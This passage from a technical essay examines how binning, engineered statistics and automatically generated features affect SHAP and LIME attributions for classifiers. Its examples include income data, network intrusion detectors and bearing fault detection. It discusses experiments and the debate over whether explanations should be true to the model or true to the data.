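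The data set has only eight features, so for a feature to move 20 places, the ranking must count the yes/no columns that Hwang and colleagues made from the categorical features. Most of those columns probably have attributions near zero for any one person, so a tiny change in attribution can move age past a dozen of them. The drops from first place are better evidence of a substantial change.

The paper also shows the effect on one person with a frozen classifier. Replacing exact ages with 12 ranges of equal width moved age from first place to fifth and reduced its weight from 0.99 to 0.37. A made-up loan example in the paper explains why this can happen. The four applicants are 30, 40, 50 and 40 years old, and the lender rejects Ann, who is 30. When SHAP substitutes the other applicants' exact ages for Ann's, all three differ from hers. If the lender records only "below 50" or "50 and above",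 two of the three have the same value as Ann, so substituting their ages changes nothing and age gets a smaller attribution.

Similarly, putting White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one race category could bring the attribution of race close to zero. This may be entirely faithful for a classifier trained on the merged categories, because it never receives the distinction and so can't use it directly. But other columns may carry some of the same information, so a low attribution for race doesn't show that the classifier's predictions don't depend on race, even indirectly. Averages can also be misleading. With only the categories "Asian" and "everyone else", the average attribution of race fell, but it rose among the few people for whom race was still the most important feature.

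Hwang and colleagues define fidelity as the share of people for whom the attributions add up to the class originally predicted. This is a very narrow test because SHAP's attributions add up by construction. The score therefore mainly measures how often binning leaves the predicted class unchanged, regardless of how the total is divided among the features. It stayed at 88% or more even when age had fallen far down the ranking, so a dishonest developer could use binning to make a protected feature look unimportant.

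### Splitting a category into columns

Hwang and colleagues add up the attributions of the yes/no columns for race to get a single number, as Pyreal does for categorical features split into several columns. This sum generally differs from the attribution race would have received as one feature.

Suppose a tree outputs 1, meaning high income, for managers who work full time. Occupation is encoded as separate columns, and the tree checks that "clerk" is 0, that "manager" is 1 and that the person works full time. KernelSHAP explains the output for a full-time manager, using background data that consist of one part-time clerk, for whom the output is 0. If KernelSHAP treats occupation as a single feature, the output is 1 only when both occupation and working hours have the manager's values, so each gets an attribution of 1/2. If it treats the columns as separate features, all three features must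 have the manager's values, so each gets 1/3. Occupation's total attribution rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and that of working hours falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither the tree nor the working-hours column has changed. With separate columns, KernelSHAP also runs the tree on an input that is both a clerk and a manager, which is impossible if each person has one occupation.

Amoukou and colleagues prove that treating the columns of a categorical feature as one feature, so that they enter and leave the calculation together, recovers the original attributions. In their simulation with one categorical and three numerical features, summing the columns' separate attributions often gave the wrong sign. Their proof applies to Shapley values that average only over inputs compatible with the known features. For the Shapley values that KernelSHAP computes, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based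 models* (2023) likewise recommends a variant that takes the grouping of the columns into account.

A simpler approach is to split categorical features into columns inside the pipeline, after the explanation method has altered the input. Patel does this with a classifier that receives 106 columns, while the explanations cover only the 12 original features. Every altered copy then has exactly one occupation, although that occupation may be unlikely for the person's age and education.

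### One binned column and a frozen forest

Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on UCI Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000, and then froze it. A binning step replaced each age with the midpoint of its range. The six binnings used three, five or ten ranges, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people with each binning and with exact ages. Patel turned off LIME's default binning, which would have binned the exact ages too.

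To measure the noise floor, Patel explained the same people again with exact ages and different random seeds, for a total of three runs with KernelSHAP and five with LIME. Between two runs, the attribution of age typically changed by 0.00036 for KernelSHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. KernelSHAP's attributions are in units of probability, while LIME's coefficients without bins are slopes per standard deviation of the feature, so the table compares each method with its own noise floor. A change is "large" if it exceeds 95% of the changes between KernelSHAP's reruns.

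| Age ranges | KernelSHAP: median change | Multiple of floor | LIME: median change | Multiple of floor | People whose predicted class changed | Large KernelSHAP change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
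| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.8% | 45% |

KernelSHAP's attribution changed by more than its noise floor for all six binnings, but LIME's did so for only two. One of those two, the binning into three ranges with equal counts, is doubtful because LIME's change falls just below the floor if we express attributions as shares of the total.

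Binning can have an effect even when the multiple is below 1. Patel used the same seed for the binned and unbinned explanations in each comparison, so without binning the two would have been identical. Even LIME's difference of 0.0001 is therefore an effect of binning, but someone who compared two ordinary LIME runs couldn't distinguish it from chance.

The large multiples also need some care, because the noise floor depends on the number of samples. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) suggests that KernelSHAP's variance is inversely proportional to that number, in which case four times as many samples would halve the floor and double every multiple. Patel sampled 1,500 groups of features. Twelve features form only 4,096 groups, and evaluating all of them would bring the floor to zero for a fixed background. The absolute changes are easier to interpret. With three ranges of equal width, the typical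 change was about two percentage points of probability, or 5% of the total attribution. With ten ranges containing equal numbers of data points, it was less than a tenth of a percentage point, which few users would care about.

KernelSHAP's floor may also be too low. Patel's reruns drew new groups of features, but the paper doesn't mention drawing new background data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, drew a new set of 100 background rows for each of five runs. On a credit data set, two runs for the same person and the same neural network ranked different features first 43% of the time. Including this variation might well raise the floor above the smallest of KernelSHAP's changes.

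Experiments that retrain the classifier need another noise floor, because training again on the same data with a different seed can also change the explanations. The 2026 paper by Hwang and colleagues measures this variation separately from the variation caused by rerunning the explanation method. Retraining generally had the larger effect on the two small data sets, and rerunning the method had the larger effect on the two large ones, which included the Virginia income data. The 2025 study reports neither noise floor, so some of its smaller changes in rank could be noise. Patel also trained a second forest on binned ages and explained its predictions for 60 people. The attributions of age changed about twice as much as with the frozen forest and five ranges, but that experiment can't separate the effect of the new forest from the effect of the bins.

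Binning age barely changed the classifier's performance or the order of its features by importance. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if a classifier ranks every high earner above every low earner and 0.5 if it ranks them at random, was 0.914 with exact ages and at least 0.909 with binned ages. In the median case, the top three features stayed the same under every binning, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders was at least 0.979. A shortlist of important features would therefore stay the same, but the estimate of how much age contributed would change.

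This is consistent with the shifts of up to 20 places in the earlier study, because Patel reports medians, while 20 places was the most extreme case. Patel also ranks 12 whole features instead of a long list of yes/no columns. Age itself moved by at least one place for 80% of people in the KernelSHAP explanations of the forest with three ranges of equal width.

### Binning as a change of input

For KernelSHAP, Patel proves that explaining the binned pipeline is the same as explaining the original forest for a person with a binned age, using background data with binned ages. If we write $\text{splice}(x,b,S)$ for an altered copy that takes the features in a group $S$ from the instance $x$ and the rest from a background row $b$, then

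$$q\big(\text{splice}(x,b,S)\big)=\text{splice}\big(q(x),q(b),S\big)$$

The age in the copy comes from one row or the other, so it doesn't matter whether we bin it before or after combining them. With three ranges of equal width, an age of 38 becomes 29.2 and an age of 52 becomes 53.5. A copy made from a 38-year-old and a 52-year-old therefore has an age of 29.2 or 53.5 in either case. The forest receives the same inputs and returns the same outputs, and KernelSHAP fits the same attributions to them. For any set $B$ of background rows and the same sample of groups,

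$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f\circ q,\,x,\,B)=\text{KernelSHAP}(f,\,q(x),\,q(B))$$

where $f\circ q$ is the pipeline that bins first and then classifies. Patel checked this on 12 people and found a difference of exactly zero. The attributions for a 38-year-old in the binned pipeline are those that the original forest would get for someone aged 29.2.

The argument fails for LIME because LIME doesn't take the ages of its copies from existing rows. With its own bins turned off, it draws new ages using the mean and spread of the exact ages in the training data. The forest receives the midpoints of the ranges those ages fall in, but LIME fits its surrogate to the exact ages it drew, so it fits a straight line to a step function. If LIME started from $q(x)$ and binned training data, it would draw different ages and fit a different line. Patel tried both starting points, and the coefficients differed by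 up to 0.016.

### Why LIME's attribution changed less

KernelSHAP's attribution to age, as a share of the total, changed 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's. Patel gives three possible explanations, which are not equally convincing, and says that the experiment can't distinguish between them.

One possible explanation is that the two methods define attributions differently. Shapley values must add up to the prediction minus the background average, so if binning changes that difference, some attributions must change too. LIME's intercept can absorb such a shift without changing the slopes. In support of this, changes in KernelSHAP's attributions correlated with changes in predicted probability (between 0.42 and 0.76, depending on the binning), whereas for LIME the correlation was only about 0.1. But with three ranges of equal width, the median change in KernelSHAP's attribution was four times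 the median change in probability, so the change in the person's own prediction can't account for most of it, though shifts in the background average may account for some.

Another explanation is that LIME fits a line across several of the steps that binning creates, which averages them out. A rough calculation suggests that this effect is large. Suppose the probability of a high income rises by 0.01 with each year of age between 17 and 90, ages are evenly spread, and LIME weights all its copies equally. LIME's slope is 0.01 for exact ages and 0.0089 for ages binned into three ranges of equal width. In general, $k$ such ranges multiply the slope by $1-1/k^2$. KernelSHAP's attribution for a 38-year-old is 0.01 times the difference from the average age of 53.5, which gives −0.155 for the exact age and −0.243 for the binned age of 29.2. Binning therefore changes LIME's slope by 11% and KernelSHAP's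 attribution by 57%.

The same calculation implies that the change in LIME's attribution should shrink faster than the change in KernelSHAP's as the ranges get narrower, and it did. When the number of equal-width ranges increased from five to ten, LIME's change fell to less than a tenth of its earlier size and KernelSHAP's to about a third.

The last explanation is that LIME's random variation hides a real effect of similar size. This fits poorly with Patel's comparison, in which the binned and unbinned explanations shared their random draws. Any remaining noise would tend to make the measured differences larger, so it doesn't explain why LIME's change was small, though it does explain why a user wouldn't notice it.

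Patel proposes repeating the experiment with progressively narrower LIME kernels to help settle the question. If the line is averaging out the steps, LIME should start to respond once its neighbourhood is narrower than an age range.

### Local fit doesn't detect the problem

LIME's $R^2$ hardly changed in any of these comparisons. Its median was 0.545 with exact ages and between 0.543 and 0.545 with every binning, including the one that changed the attribution of age by three times the noise floor. When Patel turned LIME's default bins back on, the median rose to about 0.62, but the surrogate's components were then bins instead of ages.

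The number of those bins can affect the attribution more than anything in Patel's experiment. Garreau and von Luxburg explained one linear function of ten features at one instance, first with four bins per feature and then with five. With five, all ten coefficients fell almost to zero. This happens when a feature's average value inside the instance's bin equals its average over the other bins. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the instance's value is 1. With four bins, the two averages are 2.5 and −0.83. With five, the instance falls in the middle bin and both averages are 0.

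An older experiment had already shown that $R^2$ can favour the wrong representation. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) trained a small decision tree on ten handwriting measurements to identify which of 12 medieval copyists had written a passage of a Bible. They then used LIME to explain why the tree had assigned one passage to copyist 7, giving it the original measurements, a binned version, or a version with three randomly chosen measurements replaced by −10, a value far outside the data.

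| Representation | Mean $R^2$ over 50 runs | LIME's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Original measurements | 0.13 | the tree's features at the top, with the right signs |
| Binned measurements | 0.09 | closer to the tree's rules than the random version |
| Three random values of −10 | 0.39 | several features with the wrong sign |

The worst explanation had by far the highest $R^2$. One of the three replaced measurements was the distance between columns of text. Both of the tree's rules for copyist 7 require this value to exceed −0.10, so the tree can't choose copyist 7 when it is −10. LIME's signs were wrong for the original passage, but some of them may have been right for the altered one. The experiment used one passage and a tree that was correct only 60% of the time, so it shows that $R^2$ can mislead in this way but not how often it does.

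### When a changed attribution is still faithful

In the calculation with evenly spread ages, KernelSHAP gave age an attribution of −0.155 before binning and −0.243 afterwards. Each value is exactly right for its own pipeline. The first pipeline uses an age of 38 for this person and the second uses 29.2, which is further from the average, so age lowers the second prediction by more.

An attribution that doesn't change isn't necessarily faithful. Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME with its default bins gives the same explanation, apart from noise, to any two instances that fall into the same bins. If a classifier uses exact ages and gives very different predictions for people aged 31 and 36, but both ages fall into one bin, LIME's explanations can't reflect the difference.

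Whether the new attribution or the old one is right therefore depends on what the explanation is supposed to describe. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) similarly concludes that the best way for Shapley methods to fill in missing features depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or the data. With binning, the answer usually depends on the deployed pipeline. If the pipeline bins ages before classifying people, the explanation should use binned ages too. If the lender's classifier used Ann's exact age to reject her and only the explanation uses ranges, the attributions describe the classifier's output for a different input, even if that output is also a rejection.

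## Explaining classifiers that use engineered statistics

Binning changes only one column. Engineered statistics can rarely be changed one at a time, because several are computed from the same record and a change to that record tends to change them together. A maintenance engineer knows what a maximum or a range is, so an attribution to either is easy to read. But LIME and KernelSHAP vary the columns separately, so the attribution may reflect how the classifier treats records that can't exist.

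### One record, three columns

Suppose a classifier receives the maximum, minimum and range of a record, and computes its score for "faulty" as

$$f = 0.1 \times \text{range}$$

In the record we want to explain, the largest sample is 6 and the smallest is 2, so the range is 4 and the score is 0.4.

LIME and KernelSHAP change the maximum while leaving the range at 4, which doesn't change the score. KernelSHAP therefore gives the maximum an attribution of exactly zero, and LIME gives it zero apart from sampling noise. But raising the largest sample in the record from 6 to 7 and recomputing the statistics raises the maximum to 7, the range to 5 and the score from 0.4 to 0.5.

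As with the RMS in the earlier crest-factor example, the zero is correct for $f$, which doesn't use the maximum column, and the 0.1 is correct for the pipeline, where a higher peak changes the score.

But the question about the pipeline is harder to pose, because the effect of the maximum depends on how the record changes. If every sample rises by 1, the maximum becomes 7 and the minimum 3, and the score stays at 0.4. If the largest sample falls by 1 but the next largest is 5.9, the maximum falls only to 5.9 and the score drops by 0.01. Changing one column of $f$ is unambiguous, which is part of its appeal.

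Few developers would include all three of these columns in such a small model, but larger feature sets contain many similar relations. The square of the RMS equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, and the mean must lie between the minimum and the maximum. Dropping the redundant columns removes the exact relations but not the looser ones. For example, a record with a tall spike will usually have both a high kurtosis and a high crest factor.

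### Same predictions, different attributions

KernelSHAP and LIME can easily produce impossible inputs. Suppose KernelSHAP's background is one record with a maximum of 5, a minimum of 3 and a range of 2. Its values can be combined with those of the record above in eight ways, but only the two original records are possible. In the other six, the range differs from the maximum minus the minimum. LIME draws each column independently, so if the values have several decimal places, practically none of its copies are possible.

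This is harmless for $f$, because its formula is the same for possible and impossible inputs, but a trained classifier may behave differently on impossible ones. All three classifiers below assign the same score to any given real record. The attributions are Shapley values, computed by varying the columns separately, for background data in which the maximum averages 5, the minimum 2 and the range 3.

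| Classifier | Maximum | Minimum | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × range | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 × (maximum − minimum) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 × range + 5 × (range − maximum + minimum) | −5 | 0 | 5.1 |

Each row adds up to 0.1, the record's score minus the average score, and each is correct for its classifier. The last bracket is zero for every real record, so the training data contain no evidence for or against it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a term that large. But a forest or a neural network also produces outputs for impossible inputs, and the training data don't determine those outputs.

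### A study of intrusion detectors

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. Many of the classifiers' inputs are statistics of a flow (the traffic of one connection between two computers), such as its duration, the number of packets, and the lengths of the longest and shortest packets.

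They wrote down four kinds of rule that a real flow obeys. Durations and packet counts can't be negative, and a flow uses one of the allowed protocols. The longest packet is at least as long as the average one, which is at least as long as the shortest. Flags that exist only in TCP are zero in flows that use another protocol. Where the data include a range, it equals the maximum minus the minimum.

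Their theorem concerns two classifiers that give the same output for every valid query, meaning every query that obeys the rules. An explanation method that makes only valid queries must explain both classifiers identically, provided that it uses the same random draws. The proof follows the method step by step. The method starts with the same query for both classifiers and gets the same output, so it chooses the same next query, and so on until it finishes. Conversely, if the output for one invalid query can change the explanation, then knowing the outputs for all valid queries isn't enough to determine the explanation.

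A method of this kind would have to give all three classifiers in the table the same attributions. The hidden term in the last row couldn't affect those attributions, but they also couldn't show whether a classifier uses the range column or the other two, which may be what a developer wants to know. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the shared explanation is faithful, either.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also give a bound for methods that break the rules. The probability that two such classifiers get different explanations is at most the probability that a run contains at least one rule-breaking query. LIME makes thousands of independent draws, so the second probability is probably close to 1 and the bound guarantees little. They didn't log the queries, so the share of rule-breaking copies is unknown.

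The experiments use a version of LIME that repairs its copies. It draws a protocol from the training data, draws the categorical features from flows with that protocol, and adds random noise to the numerical features. It then restores the order of maximum, mean and minimum, caps the standard deviation at the range, sets the irrelevant flags to zero and recomputes the range. The classifier scores each copy after these repairs. The surrogate is the same as in standard LIME.

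They compared the two versions on four public data sets, each with a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. They measured rerun agreement as the overlap between the top features of repeated explanations. For faithfulness, they replaced top-ranked features with their averages and correlated the drop in the classifier's score with the size of the attributions. Averaging the published results over the three classifiers gives:

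| Data set | Rerun agreement, standard | Rerun agreement, repaired | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The paper emphasises the six settings in which standard LIME had perfect rerun agreement, where the repaired version averaged only 0.575. Agreement in those settings was already at its maximum, so it could not rise. In the other six, it rose every time, from an average of 0.31 to 0.58. Repaired LIME was thus about equally repeatable in both groups, whereas standard LIME was perfect in one and poor in the other.

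Perfect agreement is odd for a method that samples at random. One possible cause is that the classifier's output hardly varied among the copies, which would leave LIME with near-zero coefficients and a list of top features decided by tie-breaking. The published results can't confirm this because they don't include the spread of the outputs, the surrogate's fit, the number of reruns or the length of the list.

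The faithfulness correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four with neural networks. The mean for neural networks fell from 0.28 to −0.07, so on average features with larger attributions had slightly smaller effects, although in one of the four comparisons the correlation rose from −0.05 to 0.20. The mean rose from 0.38 to 0.49 for random forests and fell from 0.23 to 0.18 for XGBoost. The changes had no consistent direction, but anyone choosing an explanation method by this score would be choosing partly by how the copies were made.

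The results don't show how much the repair contributed. Standard LIME adds random noise to the features of the flow being explained, while the new version also redraws the protocol and the categorical features. A copy of a TCP flow can therefore become a flow of another protocol with all its TCP flags at zero, which could alter the attributions even if no rule applied. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they changed sampling and repair together, and they leave separating the two effects to future work.

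Like the deletion tests described earlier, the faithfulness score replaces a feature with its average, which can break the rules. If the test replaces the maximum but not the range, it queries the classifier on the kind of input that the repair was meant to eliminate. In the range example, such a test would find that the maximum has no effect and would count any attribution to it as an error. The fall from 0.28 to −0.07 may mean that repaired LIME explains neural networks badly, or that the test uses the kind of input repaired LIME is designed to avoid.

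Repaired copies can still be impossible. For example, a copy might list a flow's longest packet as 6 units, its shortest as 2, the mean as 5.9 and the standard deviation as 2. It passes the order rules because the standard deviation is less than the range of 4. But a mean so close to the maximum requires nearly every packet to be about 6 units long, so the standard deviation can't exceed about 0.6. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between inputs that obey the declared rules, inputs that resemble real data and inputs that actual traffic could produce. Their version of LIME enforced only the rules, yet it took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, roughly 14 to 18 times as long as the standard version.

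Repair also changes the meaning of a coefficient. If every copy satisfies range = maximum − minimum, a linear surrogate can reproduce $f$ with the range alone, with the other two columns, or with any mixture. Ridge regression with a light penalty on the raw columns would give coefficients of about 0.067 for the range, 0.033 for the maximum and −0.033 for the minimum, so the maximum would have a positive coefficient even though $f$ never uses it.

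Nearly duplicate features can also make explanations less stable, because small random differences decide which one ranks highest. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of classifiers that recognise activities from sensor data, describes two such cases. LIME's explanations varied when channels in brain recordings were correlated, and they varied from instance to instance when features from motion sensors were correlated. The variation between instances is weaker evidence of a fault, since two instances may really have different explanations.

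### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have debated whether a maximum that the classifier doesn't use should get any credit, mostly in connection with Shapley values, where the answer depends on how one fills in the missing features. Lundberg and Lee's definition keeps the dependence between features, while KernelSHAP varies them separately as an approximation.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Changing one of those numbers doesn't change the object, so there is no reason to change the others with it. The inputs are the only causes of the output, and one can study their effects without knowing how the features influence each other in the world.

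Their main example has two yes/no features that are always equal, each being 1 half the time, and a classifier that outputs the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. An explanation that varies the features separately gives the first feature the whole 0.5. An explanation that keeps their dependence gives each feature 0.25, even though the classifier doesn't use the second, because learning that the second is 1 also tells you that the first is 1.

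The range example works in the same way. Suppose the maximum and minimum vary independently from record to record, with the averages used in the table. Learning that the maximum is 6 raises the expected range from 3 to 4, and so does learning that the range is 4. So when the dependence among the statistics is kept, the maximum and the range get 0.05 each and the minimum gets zero. All three classifiers in the table get these same values, because they agree on every real record.

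Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead accept Lundberg and Lee's definition and try to compute the resulting values more accurately by estimating how the missing features are distributed given the known ones. They tested this on a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 statistics, including the means, maxima, minima and standard deviations of six daily series of bank data. For two statistics that were almost independent of the rest, their values agreed closely with KernelSHAP's. For the maximum balance of the checking account, which depended strongly on many other statistics, the two methods gave very different values.

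Both papers also report experiments, but these measure how well a method computes a chosen target, and the dispute is about which target is correct. Janzing and colleagues took a public set of 561 features from smartphone motion sensors, repeatedly drew four at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. Varying the features separately gave smaller errors. But they had defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is what separate variation yields for a linear model. Aas and colleagues compared methods on simulated data with ten features and cut KernelSHAP's average error from 1.18 to 0.20. They had defined the correct answer as the Shapley value with the dependence kept, so KernelSHAP was wrong by definition.

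*True to the Model or True to the Data?* says that the choice between varying features separately and preserving their dependence should depend on the purpose of the explanation. It uses lending as an example where features should be varied separately, because a rejected applicant wants to know what this particular model did and what to change. The experiment used a logistic regression on data from a lending website and replaced as many as ten of each applicant's features with their average values, in the order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the Shapley values were computed by varying features separately. Preserving the dependence attributes part of the prediction to features that the model doesn't use, and changing those features doesn't change the prediction.

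The result of this experiment was almost inevitable, for the same reason that deletion tests on linear models favour KernelSHAP. The argument also assumes that an applicant can change one feature at a time. That may be true of the amount requested, but it isn't true of statistics like those in the mortgage model, where someone who evens out their daily balance changes the maximum, minimum and standard deviation together. Varying features separately still correctly shows which columns the model uses, but it can be a poor guide to what an applicant should do.

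A search for genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug illustrates explanations that are true to the data. The data combined real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients with a simulated response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The choice is partly due to chance, and a biologist would want to test the whole group. Ranking genes by Shapley values that preserve the dependence between them recovered more of the 40.

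Elastic net, a form of regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, did about as well with Shapley values computed by varying the features separately. It took seconds to fit, while calculating Shapley values that keep the dependence between features took six hours on a laptop, even for a linear model and with the simplifying assumption that the features follow a joint normal distribution.

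The main practical drawback of being true to the data is that these distributions are hard to estimate. With 28 statistics, there are about 268 million possible sets of known features, and each set has its own distribution of the remaining features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that the software Aas and colleagues began now offers a broad range of estimators but doesn't provide reliable confidence intervals for the importances it returns. The paper also reports that recent releases of SHAP's version for trees vary the features separately by default.

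Whether crediting unused features is useful depends on the purpose of the explanation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* left body mass index out of a model of five-year mortality. Explanations that preserved the dependence between features still credited the index, because it correlated with waist circumference and other features the model used. Such credit would mislead a developer who wants to know whether a leaked patient ID is among the inputs. It might help an auditor who suspects that other columns stand in for an excluded feature, although a plain correlation analysis can also detect such proxies.

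Preserving the dependence between features doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that even when the dependence is preserved, equally good models can rank two correlated features in opposite orders if the features have equal causal effects. This is compatible with the range example because the classifiers there agreed on every real record, while models trained separately agree only approximately.

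Varying the columns separately is the better way to find out which engineered statistics a classifier uses, although some queries will be impossible. To find out which properties of a record tend to go with a high score, it is better to keep the dependence between columns. Neither approach gives the effect of altering the record. Raising the peak by 1 raised the score by 0.1, but the maximum got zero from the first approach and 0.05 from the second. The 0.05 reflects how maxima and ranges vary across records, not the effect of changing this one. Measuring that effect requires changing the samples and recomputing the statistics.

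### Treating related statistics as a group

A less ambitious remedy, described earlier for the yes/no columns of a category, is to have KernelSHAP treat the maximum, minimum and range as one feature. The three values then always come from the same record, so the range always equals the maximum minus the minimum. For the classifiers in the table, the group gets 0.1 in all three cases. The explanation is correct for both $f$ and the pipeline's dependence on those three statistics, but it no longer shows which of them the classifier uses.

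Aas and colleagues instead cluster features with a high rank correlation, compute a Shapley value for each feature and add up the values within each cluster. Their 28 bank statistics formed 12 groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk of default most when the calculation kept the dependence between features, but lowered it most according to KernelSHAP, so grouping after the calculation doesn't remove the disagreement between the methods. Aas and colleagues consider their own answer more trustworthy, but the real data had no known answer to check it against.

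Choosing the groups can be difficult. One of the six daily series was the sum of the balances on three accounts, so its mean equals the sum of the three accounts' means, and a separate group for each account would put these related statistics in different groups. In the bearing example, all the statistics come from a single window, so putting everything related into one group would produce an explanation with only one item.

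### Judging an explanation by its feature names

Engineered statistics have familiar names, so readers may be tempted to judge an explanation by whether the names make sense. *UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) presents a detector for previously unseen network attacks that ends in a random forest. The paper uses LIME to explain individual decisions and evaluates the explanations for plausibility, stability and fidelity.

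LIME repeatedly highlighted features such as the maximum length of forward packets and the variance of packet lengths in flows that the forest had correctly classified as attacks. These features are plausible, and Alzubi and Stahl take this as evidence that the forest relies on meaningful signs of abnormal traffic instead of spurious correlations. But the variance of packet lengths is the square of their standard deviation, and it also changes with the maximum. If the forest also received those columns, LIME varied them separately, and its altered copies included flows that no network could carry. An analyst would have found the standard deviation or the range equally plausible, so the plausibility of the variance is not evidence that LIME picked the right feature.

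Alzubi and Stahl also judged stability by inspection. They report that explanations of representative cases looked broadly consistent, but give no number. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured rerun agreement for standard LIME with random forests on the same two data sets, and found 0.52 on CIC-IDS-2017 and 0.23 on NSL-KDD. Their forests and settings were different, so these results don't refute Alzubi and Stahl's impression, but they are a good reason to measure stability.

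The only quantitative result is a fidelity above 99%, which is how often a separate decision tree, trained to imitate the forest over the whole data set, predicts the same class as the forest. This figure doesn't measure the fidelity of LIME's local explanations, though a reader could easily assume it does, since the paper discusses them just before.

This style of evaluation is common. Kundu and colleagues write that qualitative inspection is still usual in activity recognition. In computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues found in *SoK* (2022) that only 14% of cases included a user study, so it is mostly the developers who decide what looks plausible. Alzubi and Stahl also found that explanations for flows the forest had misclassified used readable, meaningful features. Such explanations can help a developer investigate the error, but an analyst can't tell a correct alert from a wrong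 one by whether its explanation looks sensible.

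## Explaining classifiers that use automatically generated features

An analyst can understand an engineered feature such as "variance of packet lengths", even if LIME was wrong to pick it. Automatically generated features often have no meaningful name, and there may be thousands of them, many nearly identical. The reader may therefore learn almost nothing from an attribution, even when it is exactly right about the classifier.

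### What the generators produce

Of the automatically generated features, bulk statistics are the closest to engineered features. The software package tsfresh computes several hundred numbers from each series, such as the real part of its third Fourier coefficient. The catch22 set has only 22 statistics, which its developers chose from several thousand, including the length of the longest unbroken stretch above the mean. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) describes QUANT, which computes quantiles over fixed intervals of the series, its Fourier transform and its first and second differences.

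*ROCKET* (2019) instead uses 10,000 random patterns called kernels, which are lists of weights. It slides each kernel along the series, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the samples beneath them, then adds up the products and a constant. Each kernel has 7, 9 or 11 random weights, according to *HYDRA* (2022), which introduces a related method. Each kernel provides two features, the largest sum and the share of positions where the sum is positive, so a series becomes 20,000 numbers.

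*MINIROCKET* (2020) removes most of the randomness and keeps only the shares. Each kernel has nine weights, three equal to 2 and six equal to −1. A feature is therefore the share of positions at which the average of three particular samples exceeds the average of six others by more than a threshold. This formula is simple, but it would not help a maintenance engineer.

Other generators look for patterns in the training data. A shapelet is a short stretch of a series typical of one class, and the feature is the distance between the shapelet and the most similar stretch of the new series. SAX-VSM and WEASEL translate stretches of the series into short "words" and count them. WEASEL's words describe frequencies, so a feature might be how often a certain mixture of slow and fast oscillation occurs.

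For databases, programs such as Featuretools follow the links between tables and compute summaries of summaries. One column might take the average item price in each of a customer's orders and keep the highest. Principal component analysis replaces the original columns with weighted sums of all of them. A learned embedding is the list of outputs from an inner layer of a neural network, and usually nobody can describe what any one of those outputs represents.

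### Exact numbers about meaningless features

ROCKET and its successors usually pass their features to ridge regression, whose score is a weighted sum of those features. If the features are independent, computing the score's exact Shapley values takes only one multiplication per feature, so there is no need to estimate them with LIME or KernelSHAP.

The result is still hard to use. *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (2026), which predicts the fate of meltwater lakes on ice, trains ridge regression on 9,996 MINIROCKET features and at most 103 lakes. An exact explanation for one lake would have 9,996 entries, each about a kernel, and *ROCKET* notes that a single kernel may capture a relevant pattern only very approximately. 103 lakes also can't determine 9,996 coefficients, because infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit them equally well. Ridge regression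 chooses small coefficients and spreads them over many similar kernels.

LIME's default settings would make this worse. LIME would fit 9,996 coefficients to only 5,000 altered copies, so the ten kernels in the explanation would depend largely on noise.

### One quantity in ten columns

Suppose a bearing classifier computes the score $0.5k+0.2r$, where $k$ is the kurtosis and $r$ is the RMS, both rescaled to average zero. In the window we want to explain, both equal 1, so the kurtosis gets an attribution of 0.5 and the RMS 0.2.

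Suppose a feature generator puts the same kurtosis into ten columns under ten names. Ridge regression gives identical columns identical coefficients, so if the total stays at 0.5, each copy has a coefficient of 0.05. Every real window keeps the same score, but each copy now gets a tenth of the credit, 0.05, and the RMS moves to the top of the list with 0.2.

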